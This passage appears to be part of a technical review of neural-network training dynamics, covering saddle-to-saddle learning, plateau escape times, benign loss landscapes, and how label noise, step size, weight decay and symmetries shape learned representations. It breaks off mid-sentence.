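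Under gradient flow, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network continues to behave as if it had one neuron fewer. The same holds for a ReLU neuron whose weights are a positive multiple of another's, and for a neuron whose weights are all zero, provided that its activation function is zero at zero. The weight settings that satisfy such a constraint form an invariant manifold, a surface that gradient flow never leaves once on it. The number of effective units is the number left after merging or removing redundant ones. In a typical stage of training, the weights leave a saddle with h effective units, stay close to the surface for h + 1, and approach the next saddle on that surface. Linear networks thereby gain rank, ReLU networks gain kinks in their function, convolutional networks gain kernels (small filters that slide across an image),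 and attention models gain heads.

Either the data or the random initialization can keep training close to these surfaces. In linear networks, the data does this because every neuron grows fastest along the strongest mode, so the new feature spreads across the whole layer. The initialization is the cause in networks whose units depend quadratically on their incoming weights, including a simplified form of attention. A simple model of this is dv/dt = v². If two units start at 0.02 and 0.01, the second is still at about 0.0196 when the first reaches 1. Under exponential growth, it would be at 0.5. One unit therefore takes on the new feature almost alone, and which one does depends on the initialization.

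These two explanations make different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations. Making all the singular values equal removed every plateau but the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Adding units had little effect in linear networks but shortened the plateaus in the attention model, because the largest starting values were then closer together.

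The theorems on saddles and invariant manifolds cover fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. The account of how training moves between these saddles and manifolds covers only two-layer networks, and Zhang and colleagues describe part of it as heuristic. The account also has exceptions. Large random weights usually start far from any invariant manifold, so training has no clear stages. In tanh networks, small weights first grow along one direction, but this does not generally place them on an invariant manifold, so the later stages may not appear.

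Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks with large weights of low rank, near an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. Training still proceeded in stages, but without the initial plateau. When the rank was exactly what the task needed, the loss fell exponentially from the beginning. These networks learned the low-rank weights typical of rich training, even though researchers often take such a loss curve as a sign of lazy training. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that starting close to a manifold with few effective units makes training rich, whatever the size of the weights.

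### How long the first plateau lasts

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) extends part of this theory to deep networks with smooth nonlinear functions such as tanh. Rescaling is not an exact symmetry of these networks. The imbalance between adjacent layers changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where σ is the activation function and z is a neuron's input. This is zero for linear and ReLU neurons. For tanh it is about −⅔z³ near zero, so the imbalance barely changes while the activations are small.

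The length of the first plateau then depends mainly on how many layers start small. Suppose r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size. In a simplified chain with one weight per layer, the gradient for each small weight w contains the product of the other small weights, so dw/dt is proportional to wʳ⁻¹. Integrating this gives the escape time:

| Number of small layers | Escape time | Effect of making ε ten times smaller |
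|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | almost none |
| 2 | proportional to ln(1/ε) | adds a fixed delay |
| 3 | proportional to 1/ε | ten times longer |
| 4 | proportional to 1/ε² | a hundred times longer |

Rawal and DeWeese proved that the same scaling holds for the full networks. Total depth and width affect only the constant factor. They fitted this factor at one value of ε for each r from 1 to 6, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at the other values of ε.

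They also found that several features can emerge together. If the target has one output and combines several nonlinear features, the network first grows along a single direction that mixes them all in fixed proportions. A linear network with several outputs would instead learn one feature per stage. Features with opposite effects can cancel, and if this leaves no linear correlation between the inputs and the target, the theory does not apply. The theory also covers training only up to the first escape from a plateau. But as Rawal and DeWeese point out, real training stops when the compute budget runs out, so the final model lacks any component it would have learned only after leaving a later plateau.

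### A landscape without traps can still be hard

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that proofs that a landscape has no poor local minima explain less about why training works than they seem to. Researchers had long suspected that such minima were the main obstacle to training, and they took these proofs as an explanation of its success. The paper studies tree tensor networks, which generalize deep linear networks. Each node of a tree combines the vectors from its branches by a function that is linear in each vector separately, such as a product. These networks can compute any logical formula that uses each input once, including parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1.

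Furman and colleagues proved that when the network can represent the target exactly, any local minimum whose weights have the smallest sum of squares among all settings computing the same function is a global minimum. Gradient flow preserves this minimum-norm property if the starting weights have it, much as it preserves balance in the two-weight network. Local minima without the property may not be global, but any setting that doesn't fit the target exactly still has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises.

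But these networks can also represent targets that gradient descent cannot learn in a reasonable time. If the target is the parity of an unknown subset of n bits, an older theorem implies that no method relying on average gradients can learn every such target in a number of steps polynomial in n. The landscape has no traps for either the easy or the hard targets, so the absence of traps cannot explain why gradient descent learns the easy ones in a reasonable time.

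Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddles are responsible. In these networks, every critical point that is not a global minimum uses less than the network's full capacity, as in Zhang and colleagues' stages. For the parity of all n bits, one such point gives both answers equal weight on every input. The loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1) within a small distance r of that point, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow there. With 32 bits, halving r divides this bound by 2¹⁷, or 131,072.

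The example shows that neither the absence of bad minima nor the existence of a downhill path guarantees that gradient descent will find a solution in time. It does not prove that saddles cause the hardness, because the hardness theorem is about parities of unknown subsets, while the saddle calculation is about a single known parity. Furman and colleagues also did not show that training passes near this saddle.

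### What the solution set leaves out

In the two-weight and linear examples, different runs have the same solution set but end with different representations. The difference comes from the starting point and the landscape away from the minima. In one sense this is trivial, since gradient flow depends only on the landscape and the starting point. The explanation becomes informative when a few quantities, such as a² − b² or the singular values of the data, are enough to predict the result without simulating the run. The theory provides such quantities for small linear networks. For the broader class, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their list of saddles is complete.

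The training rule also affects the representation. If the two-weight network starts at (0.2, 0.1) again but a trains at ten times the rate of b, gradient flow conserves a²/10 − b², and the run ends at about (1.77, 0.57) instead of (1.01, 0.99). The entry in the similarity matrix triples, even though the loss function, its solutions and the starting point are unchanged.

### The same picture from different internals

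*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns the pixel's color, so one image shows its output for every possible input. Each hidden neuron's activations can also be shown as an image, which makes the neuron's role unusually easy to see.

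The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm changed the networks behind the chosen images, adding neurons and connections over the generations. Kumar and colleagues took an evolved network that generates an image of a skull and converted it into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then used SGD to train a network with the same layers from random weights to reproduce the skull.

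The outputs look identical, but the hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it distorted the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. They suspect it is also common in large language models, but their evidence there is indirect and consists of inconsistent answers to similar questions.

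Kumar and colleagues attribute the contrast to the order of learning. Among the skull image's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything resembling a skull, and later images built on it, whereas SGD trained its network on the final image from the start. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed much more than the order. The evolved network had started small and grown, its connections were sparse, and people who liked symmetrical pictures had selected it. The detailed comparisons cover only three images, and the judgments are largely visual. To test whether the regular features were present in the SGD-trained network in rotated form, Kumar and colleagues examined its principal components and moved its weights in random directions, and still found disorder. They also cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, in which the same type of evolutionary algorithm produced larger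 networks than the originals when given Picbreeder images as fixed targets. This is some evidence that the contrast comes from the aim of the search rather than from a flaw specific to SGD.

Later work shows that the wiring accounts for part of the contrast. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's pattern of connections, randomized the remaining weights and trained them by gradient descent. The hidden features became partly regular, and many were symmetric, although training never recovered the original solution. In another experiment, they repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained the rest, which cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more regular. They scored such networks by changing one weight at a time and using a vision-language model to judge whether the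 image still showed the same object. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero, so having few connections was not enough. But removing connections changes both the solution set and the paths through the landscape, so these experiments can't separate their effects.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes two of Kumar's co-authors, changes the loss but not the architecture. It trains a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activations, and penalizes the first network when the reconstruction fails. With the penalty, gradient descent drew a nearly identical butterfly using much more regular hidden patterns. Gradient descent can therefore find regular solutions when the landscape favors them. But the penalty directly rewards regularity, so this result does not explain why ordinary training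 produces irregular solutions.

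## Do noise and step size move training towards flatter solutions?

In the two-weight network, finite steps and noise slowly erase the imbalance a² − b² that gradient flow would preserve.

### One step at a time on ab = 1

Let r = ab − 1 be the residual, the amount by which the output misses its target. One step of gradient descent replaces a by a − 2ηrb and b by b − 2ηra. If we square the new weights and subtract, the terms in ηrab cancel, which leaves

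new (a² − b²) = (1 − 4η²r²) × old (a² − b²).

A small step with a nonzero residual therefore shrinks the imbalance between the weights. In plain gradient descent, the residual usually vanishes before the imbalance shrinks much. A run from (2, 0.1) with η = 0.05 loses only about 1% of its imbalance.

Noisy labels keep the residual alive. Suppose we add a fresh random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, to the desired output at every step. Then r² averages about 0.25 even when ab is close to 1. Each step removes about 4 × 0.05² × 0.25 = 0.25% of the imbalance, which halves in roughly 277 steps. Starting from (2, ½), the run fluctuates around these points:

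| Steps | a² − b² | Similarity matrix (a²) | Curvature across the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 8.5 |
| 277 | 1.88 | 2.31 | 5.5 |
| 555 | 0.94 | 1.57 | 4.4 |
| 832 | 0.47 | 1.26 | 4.1 |
| 1,386 | 0.12 | 1.06 | 4.0 |

The noise moves the run towards (1, 1), one of the two flattest solutions, and changes the representation along the way. The true drift is slightly faster than the drift in the table, because the noise also makes ab fluctuate. At a point with curvature h, these fluctuations raise the average of r² by a factor of about 1/(1 − ηh/2), which is 1.27 at (2, ½) and 1.11 at (1, 1).

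The halving time is proportional to 1/η². With a step ten times smaller, fitting the data takes about ten times as many steps, but halving the imbalance takes a hundred times as many. A run with small steps therefore fits the data first, then moves slowly along the solution set.

### The general theorems

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a version of this for networks of any width and depth. They assumed squared loss, bounded label noise that is independent at every step, and a model with bounded derivatives up to third order. Under these conditions, a setting with zero training error attracts nearby runs exactly when it is a local minimum, among all such settings, of

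(1/n) Σ ‖∇f_θ(x_i)‖².

This is the average squared sensitivity of the outputs to small changes in the weights. In the two-weight network it equals a² + b². At zero loss it is half the trace of the Hessian, where the trace is the sum of all the curvatures.

Blanc and colleagues also worked out the penalty's effect in some small networks. In a two-layer tanh network of any width, trained on a single example, every hidden neuron at a local minimum of the penalty is either silent or has one of two activations, equal in size and opposite in sign. In ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs, the penalty removes unnecessary changes in the learned function between bending upwards and bending downwards, so the noise changes the function between the training points as well as the representation.

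That analysis follows a run only over a very short distance. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) joined many such stretches and proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a point where the gradient of L + λR is nearly zero. Here L is the training loss, R is a penalty on curvature, and λ = ησ²/B sets the penalty's strength, where η is the step size, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and B is the number of examples per step. Each curvature h adds −ln(1 − ηh/2)/(2η) to R. This is about h/4 for small steps, but it grows without limit as h approaches 2/η, so large steps penalize the sharpest directions most.

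The theorem requires a smooth model, a step size clearly below the stability limit, and a start near a solution. It also excludes losses whose gradient becomes too small near the minimum. It guarantees only a near-stationary point of the penalized loss, which need not be the flattest solution.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes the whole motion along the solution set as the step size η goes to zero, over a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Its theorem allows other kinds of noise, but it requires a smooth solution set and a loss that rises quadratically in every direction leaving that set. This excludes points such as the origin for the loss a²b², where two lines of solutions cross. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) derives a candidate for the motion near such points under one kind of noise.

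### Why the form of the noise matters

Label noise multiplies the gradient of the output by a random number. In the two-weight network, that gradient is (b, a), which points straight across the valley, so the noise itself never pushes the run along the curve. The run drifts because the valley widens towards (1, 1), which gives the average gradient over many fluctuations across the valley a small component in that direction. Li, Wang and Arora proved that under label noise the limiting motion is deterministic and descends the trace of the Hessian.

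Isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, adds a random walk along the solution set, and its drift lowers the product of the nonzero curvatures instead of their sum. On ab = 1, this drift is too weak to keep training near (1, 1). In the small-step limit, a long run spends equal time in equal ranges of ln a, out to arbitrarily large values. So isotropic noise gives this network no lasting preference for one representation.

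Ordinary SGD has neither kind of noise in pure form. Its randomness comes from the choice of examples. If the network fits every example exactly, every example's gradient is zero, so the noise disappears and training stops, however sharp the solution is. When the loss is above zero, the noise can change in ways that no fixed penalty describes. For example, Damian and colleagues constructed a case in which SGD cycles forever.

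Data that no network can fit exactly may supply the missing noise. Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise of size δ is the same as training on two copies of every example, one with label y + δ and the other with y − δ. Text is somewhat similar, since the same words can have many continuations. But Blanc and colleagues suggested the extension to hard-to-fit data as a direction for research and did not prove it.

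### Which solutions a step size excludes

Even without noise, a large step size can keep gradient descent from settling at a sharp minimum. With step size η, each step near a minimum with curvature h multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the error changes sign and grows at every step unless gradient descent lands exactly on the minimum.

On ab = 1 the curvature is 2(a² + b²), so the stability limit translates directly into a limit on the representation:

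| Step size η | Curvature limit 2/η | Similarity matrix entries a² that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 0.05 to 19.95 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.10 to 9.90 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.21 to 4.79 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.50 to 2.00 |
| above 0.5 | below 4 | none |

The solution (4, ¼), with curvature 32.1, is stable at η = 0.05 but not at η = 0.1. A run that starts at (4, 0.26) with the larger step has an initial residual of 0.04, which roughly doubles in size and changes sign at each of the first six steps. When the residual peaks at −5.8, 4η²r² is greater than 1, so the next step reverses the sign of the imbalance and shrinks it to a third of its size. The run then converges to about (0.73, 1.38), where the entry in the similarity matrix has fallen from 16 to 0.53 and the curvature is 4.8, far below the limit of 20.

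A step size thus rules out some representations but doesn't determine which of the rest training finds. With the same step size, the run could have stayed at (3, ⅓) if it had started there.

### The edge of stability

Deep networks usually end much closer to the limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained many networks with gradient descent on the full training set. The largest curvature tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. Once it reached the limit, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction and the loss sometimes went up, but training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over longer periods.

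When the researchers cut the step size mid-run from 2/200 to 2/300, the curvature immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new limit. This is good evidence that the step size limits the curvature. Avoiding the limit altogether would take impractically small steps. Under gradient flow, the largest curvature of one standard image network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying under the limit would have required a step size below 0.0009.

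Large steps therefore keep the curvature of these networks from rising as far as it otherwise would, but they don't lead training to the flattest solution. In the two-weight network, training doesn't push the curvature up as strongly near the solutions, so the run above could settle far below the limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that matrix factorization and two-layer networks often show a similar gap between the final curvature and the limit.

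Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain the ceiling by averaging over the oscillations. Let S be the largest curvature and u its direction, and suppose the weights are displaced by x along u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The second term drives the oscillation. It averages to zero, because x is positive as often as it is negative. But x² is never negative, so the third term survives the averaging and pushes the weights towards lower curvature. The averaged path, called a central flow, is

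dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½v∇S),

where w stands for the weights and v is the average of x². Only one value of v keeps S exactly at 2/η, namely v = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩/‖∇S‖². Substituting it removes from the gradient step precisely the part that would have raised the curvature. When several curvatures reach the limit together, a similar formula covers them all.

The derivation is informal, but its predictions are accurate. In a small vision transformer trained with η = 0.01, the largest curvature reached 200 at about step 2,900. From then on, gradient flow moved steadily away from the actual weights, while the central flow stayed close to them. The theory does not explain why curvature rises, and it covers only training on all the data at once. With SGD, larger steps and smaller batches also keep the curvature lower, but the curvature doesn't settle at a fixed value.

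### Effects on the hidden layers

In some simple models, flattening is enough to determine the representation. One example is a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and independent noise on every output. Its label-noise penalty is a weighted sum of squared weights. The solutions that minimize this penalty all have the same similarity matrix, which is, up to a constant factor, the task-determined matrix that Braun and colleagues found for the smallest weights.

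Noise can also turn lazy training into rich training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, studied a wide network with one output, started in the lazy regime with large first-layer weights and small second-layer ones. For neuron i, with incoming weights w_i and outgoing weight a_i, one step on input x changes ‖w_i‖² − a_i² by

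−η²r²((w_i·x)² − a_i²‖x‖²).

This is the same calculation as for two weights. Since a_i is small, the change is usually negative, and label noise makes it continue, so the incoming weights shrink. Once both layers are small, the network behaves as if it had been initialised with small weights, and its neurons turn towards the input direction that the task requires.

The paper proves that with high probability every neuron leaves the lazy regime by step 384√(ln m)/(σ²η²√m), where m is the number of neurons. Wider networks appear to escape sooner partly because a neuron counts as lazy only while its weights have moved by less than 1/√m, a threshold that shrinks as m grows. The proof also requires very small steps and switches to noiseless gradient descent for the second stage. In an experiment on 64 images, a nonlinear network departed from lazy behavior when trained with label noise but not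 without it.

Li, Wang and Arora proved a related result for a linear model that writes each coefficient as u² − v². When only κ of the d true coefficients are nonzero, training with label noise recovers them from almost any initialization using a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, while gradient descent in the lazy regime needs a number proportional to d.

Finite steps can also change how a network divides up its work. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry ...*, analyzed networks in which H parallel chains of L linear layers add their outputs. Under gradient flow, the chain that starts slightly ahead on a feature ends up carrying all of it. If chain h carries an amount σ_h of a feature, the curvature at the solution is

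L Σ σ_h^(2 − 2/L).

All splits are equally sharp with two layers, but with more than two, an equal split minimizes this sum and lowers the curvature, multiplying it by H^(2/L − 1).

With two chains of 20 layers and a feature of strength 1, the curvature is 20 if one chain carries the whole feature and about 10.7 if they share it equally. With a step size below 0.1, one chain ends up carrying the whole feature. Between 0.1 and about 0.187, gradient descent first concentrates the feature in one chain, then becomes unstable and moves part of it to the other until the curvature falls to the stability limit for that step size. At η = 0.15, a split of about 77 to 23 is just flat enough to be stable.

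All these runs have the same loss surface and starting point, so the step size alone determines whether one pathway or both represent the feature. The theory assumes that the layers are balanced and aligned with the task, and the process breaks down at much larger step sizes. Kim and Lee saw the same switch between one pathway and both in a three-layer tanh network with two pathways.

### Drift after the loss has stopped falling

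Noise can keep changing a representation even when no flatter solution is available. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analyzed a linear network that copies its input through a wide hidden layer, trained with SGD and weight decay. Weight decay rules out most of the rescalings that would preserve the function, but rotating the hidden activations still doesn't raise the loss. The weights fluctuate around the solution set and drift randomly along it, which makes the hidden activations rotate together. Single neurons change their responses completely, but the similarity matrix only fluctuates around a fixed value. The representations of inputs that the network sees more often drift more slowly.

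Part of this noise comes from input the network has learned to ignore. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, compared four networks with different learning rules and found that representations drift faster when the irrelevant part of the input has more variance or more dimensions. In the simplest network, only inputs that mix relevant and irrelevant parts disturb the weights, because an input with only relevant parts requires no correction and one with only irrelevant parts produces no output to learn from.

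Drift can change the similarity matrix in nonlinear networks too. Suppose a network copies a two-dimensional input using four ReLU neurons that respond to directions 90° apart. If these directions lie along the axes, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) activate different neurons, so their inner product in the hidden layer is 0. Rotating all four directions by 45° changes the inner product to ½, but the network still copies every input perfectly. If the data distribution is unchanged by rotation, both solutions are equally flat and have equally large weights. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) reports this kind of drift in ReLU networks during continued SGD. In one run, the weights of 15 neurons gathered into four directions 90° apart, but the similarity matrix kept changing.

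Such drift matters to anyone who reads information from a hidden layer. Braun and colleagues simulated a random walk on the solution set of a linear network and found that a decoder fitted to the initial activations quickly lost accuracy, even though the network's function never changed.

### Does ordinary training last long enough?

These processes slow down at different rates as the step size shrinks. Leaving out constant factors, which can be large, the numbers of steps are:

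| Process | Steps | η = 0.1 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the data | 1/η | 10 | 1,000 |
| Drift towards flatter solutions under label noise | 1/η² | 100 | 1 million |
| Random rotation of the hidden layer | 1/η³ | 1,000 | 1 billion |

The last row applies when the noise along the solution set vanishes on the set itself, as in Pashakhanloo's models. If it doesn't vanish there, the rotation takes about 1/η² steps.

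Averaging over many examples slows the label-noise drift further. If each step on the two-weight network averaged 256 independent noisy labels, the halving time would rise from 277 steps to about 71,000. By comparison, 160 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, in batches of 256, take about 31,000 steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, speeds up the drift. At the common setting of 0.9, it makes the penalty ten times stronger.

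Experiments show that the drift can be fast enough in a real network. Damian and colleagues started a ResNet-18 from two solutions that fit all the CIFAR-10 training labels but reached only 76% and 48% accuracy on test images. They then trained it in batches of 256, randomly flipping 20% of the labels. From both starts, the network moved to flatter solutions, as measured by the trace of the Hessian. Test accuracy rose to the level of ordinary SGD in the first case and to within one percentage point of it in the second. The experiment did not measure how the hidden layers changed.

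When the network fits clean labels exactly, there is no comparable drift, so longer training would not help. The curvature ceiling does not require long training, since it takes effect as soon as the largest curvature reaches 2/η. It also has a counterpart in optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight separately, such as Adam. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and found that its oscillations likewise steer training towards regions where the optimizer can take larger steps.

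## Do symmetries draw training towards particular representations?

Weight decay and gradient noise can pull training into symmetric configurations, in which some neurons are silent or identical. So the symmetries that account for much of the solution set can also influence which solution a run reaches.

### Mirrors in parameter space

Swapping two neurons is a reflection R of the parameters, because doing it twice restores the original setting. If the loss has this symmetry, then L(Rθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides gives

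R∇L(Rθ) = ∇L(θ).

If the reflection R does not change the parameters θ, so that Rθ = θ, then it does not change the gradient there either, and R∇L(θ) = ∇L(θ). A gradient step from θ therefore leads to parameters that R also does not change. The set of all such parameters is the mirror, and it is an invariant manifold, which means that training that starts on it never leaves. The same argument applies to each example's loss separately, so the noise of SGD cannot push training off the mirror either.

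The two-weight network's loss, (ab − 1)², stays the same if we swap the weights, which reflects them across the line a = b. It also stays the same if we swap them and flip both signs, which reflects them across the line a = −b. A run that starts at (½, −½) stays on the line a = −b, where the output is −a² and can never reach 1, and ends at the saddle at the origin.

| Reflection | Mirror | Representation on the mirror |
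|---|---|---|
| Swap two neurons | Both have the same weights | Two neurons carry one feature |
| Flip the signs of all a tanh neuron's weights | All its weights are zero | The neuron is silent |
| Reverse one hidden direction in two adjacent matrices (linear networks, attention) | Both matrices ignore that direction | One dimension fewer |

A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 mirrors of the first kind, one for each pair of neurons. But random initial weights almost never lie exactly on a mirror, so mirrors matter only if something pulls training towards them.

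### How weight decay and noise pull training in

Let δ be the signed distance from a mirror. Reflection turns δ into −δ without changing the loss, so near the mirror the loss is about L₀ + ½hδ², with no term proportional to δ. Weight decay with penalty γ‖θ‖² adds γδ². If leaving the mirror helps to fit the data, h is negative, but the mirror still attracts training once γ exceeds −h/2. Ziyin (2024) proved in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* that if the curvature of the loss is bounded below, every minimum lies on the mirror when weight decay is strong enough. The theorem does not imply that the weight decay normally used in training is strong enough.

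In a two-layer linear network with weight decay γ, each mode of strength s adds (ab − s)² + γ(a² + b²) to the loss, where a and b are its weights in the two layers. This term is smallest when ab = s − γ, or when ab = 0 if s is below γ. With γ = 0.5, modes of strength 4, 1 and 0.3 end at 3.5, 0.5 and 0, so the weakest vanishes from the hidden layer. With the same weight decay, a single-layer model would learn 2.67, 0.67 and 0.2, keeping all three.

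Weight decay also selects a single solution in the coin example, which curvature could not do. Swapping w₁ and w₂ leaves the training loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² unchanged, although it changes the outputs on new inputs. As Ziyin notes for the same loss, any positive weight decay puts the minimum on the mirror w₁ = w₂, so the model gives the coin and the end of the level equal weight.

Noise can have a similar effect. Near the mirror, the part of each example's gradient that points away from it is proportional to δ, so an SGD step multiplies δ by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Its average is 1.05, so δ grows on average. But one step of each kind multiplies δ by 0.9, so in a typical run δ shrinks towards zero. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Collapse* that this can happen even where the mirror is a saddle or a local maximum of the loss.

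The noise has to be strong relative to the signal in the data. In the two-weight network, label noise of standard deviation ζ pulls a nearby run into the origin only if ηζ² exceeds about 1, for small steps. The label noise that moved a run from (2, ½) towards (1, 1) had ηζ² = 0.0125, so it could move the run towards a flatter solution but was too weak to drive both weights to zero.

In a simplified linear network, Chen and colleagues found that noise also sets a threshold, proportional to the step size, below which modes collapse. Cutting the step size later lowers the threshold, but a mode that has come very close to zero takes a long time to grow back.

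They also looked for collapse in VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. After training, many layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly the same incoming weights and nearly the same outgoing weights as each other. Larger steps generally left fewer distinct neurons, as did training for longer at a large step size, even after the training loss had levelled off. The theory predicts that smaller batches should act like larger steps, but the effect of batch size was more complicated. Noise is therefore a plausible cause of the grouping, but the simple theory does not fully describe it.

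Weight decay produces similar groups. When Ziyin trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, neurons in the layer before the output formed blocks with strongly correlated activity. Such blocks were rare without weight decay.

### An effective loss for noisy steps

Unlike a reflection, a continuous symmetry such as rescaling gives a whole curve of equivalent solutions. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) study which of these solutions SGD tends to find. They construct an effective loss on which gradient flow approximates SGD on the original loss.

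Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights from θ to about θ − ηg + ½η²Hg, where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. A gradient step goes only to θ − ηg. Adding (η/4)‖g‖² to the loss cancels the extra term, because the gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg. Doing this for each batch and averaging gives

F(θ) = L(θ) + γ‖θ‖² + (η/4) E‖∇ℓ_B(θ)‖²,

where ℓ_B is the loss on a random batch. By analogy with thermodynamics, they call the last term an entropy and its pull on the weights an entropic force.

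They proved that a continuous symmetry of the loss can also be a symmetry of F only if it preserves the length of the parameter vector. Rescaling changes this length, so it is not a symmetry of F. Rotations, swaps and sign flips remain symmetries of F, although Adam's separate step sizes for each parameter break the rotation symmetry. Rotating the hidden activations leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, so the entropic term can select a similarity matrix without determining the roles of single neurons.

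The theory also predicts how gradients divide between layers. If we rescale two adjacent layers of a ReLU network, multiplying the first by c and dividing the second by c, the first layer's gradient shrinks by a factor of c and the second's grows by c. At a minimum of F, no such change can help, which requires

η(E‖g₁‖² − E‖g₂‖²) = 4γ(‖W₁‖² − ‖W₂‖²).

Without weight decay, the two layers must have equal average squared gradients, but if weight decay dominates, the layers must have equally large weights. In a two-layer ReLU network, Ziyin and colleagues found that the gradients became more balanced as the entropic term fell.

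The preferred solutions are only sometimes the flattest. With one output, as in the two-weight network, label noise leads to the flattest solutions. With several outputs, if some labels are noisier than others, the minimum of F can be arbitrarily sharp. For example, in a two-layer linear network that copies a two-dimensional input, label noise with variances of 1.98 and 0.02 on the two outputs leads to a solution whose total curvature is about 2.3 times that of the flattest solution.

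### How SGD divides the identity between layers

*Learning the identity* tests this theory on the network f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x, in which each layer adds its output to its input. The targets are the inputs plus fresh random noise. The obvious solution is to set both weight matrices to zero, but setting I + W₁ = A and I + W₂ = A⁻¹ also solves the task for any invertible matrix A. The hidden activations are then Ax, and the matrix G = AᵀA determines their similarity matrix.

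On this solution set the loss is constant, and the entropic term is

(ηd/B) [Tr G + Tr(ΣG⁻¹)],

where d is the number of input dimensions, B the batch size and Σ the covariance of the label noise. The first trace penalizes large hidden activations. The second penalizes a second layer with large weights for noisy outputs. Their sum is smallest at G = Σ^(1/2), so the first layer should stretch each direction by the fourth root of its noise variance. If one output has 16 times the noise variance of another, the first layer should stretch the corresponding input twice as much, and the second layer should undo this. The noise in the labels thus shapes the representation, even though the function being learned is simply the identity.

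SGD followed this law closely in networks with 16 dimensions. Across nine combinations of step size and batch size, the average relative error in G ranged from 0.005 to 0.048. Setting the weights to zero would have given an error of 0.585. When all outputs were equally noisy, the first layer approximately preserved lengths and angles but was generally not the identity matrix. Adding weight decay brought it close to the identity. With unequal noise, weight decay moved the stretching factors towards 1, but they did not reach it. In deeper networks, only the first and last layers adapted to the noise, and the middle layers scaled all directions equally.

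The choice of parameters mattered as much as the noise. The researchers wrote each W as a product of two trainable matrices, which does not change which functions the network can compute. The entropic term then has only one minimum on the solution set, where both factors are zero, and SGD converged to it. The added parts of the layers shrank to about 0.2% of the size of the input, compared with about 90% for ordinary weights under equal noise. ReLU networks behaved similarly.

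No one has proved that SGD reaches the minimum of the effective loss, and one experiment suggests that it does not always. When the directions of greatest input variance lay at 45° to those of greatest label noise, the learned G differed more from the prediction, and smaller steps did not remove the discrepancy. The experiments used a constant step size, new data at every step and up to several million steps, so they do not show how close to that minimum a typical training run would get.

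### Do different models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if their architectures, data or modalities differ. The most striking evidence is the similarity between the representations of vision models and language models.

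Ziyin and colleagues proved a strong version for deep linear networks. In their setup, two networks learn the same linear task with the same label noise, but each receives the inputs multiplied by its own invertible matrix. The networks can differ in depth and width, as long as both are wide enough. At the global minimum of the effective loss, without weight decay and in the limit of small steps, every hidden layer of one network has the same similarity matrix, up to scale, as every hidden layer of the other.

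The two-layer case shows why the inputs' encoding makes no difference. At a solution, the entropic term is proportional to

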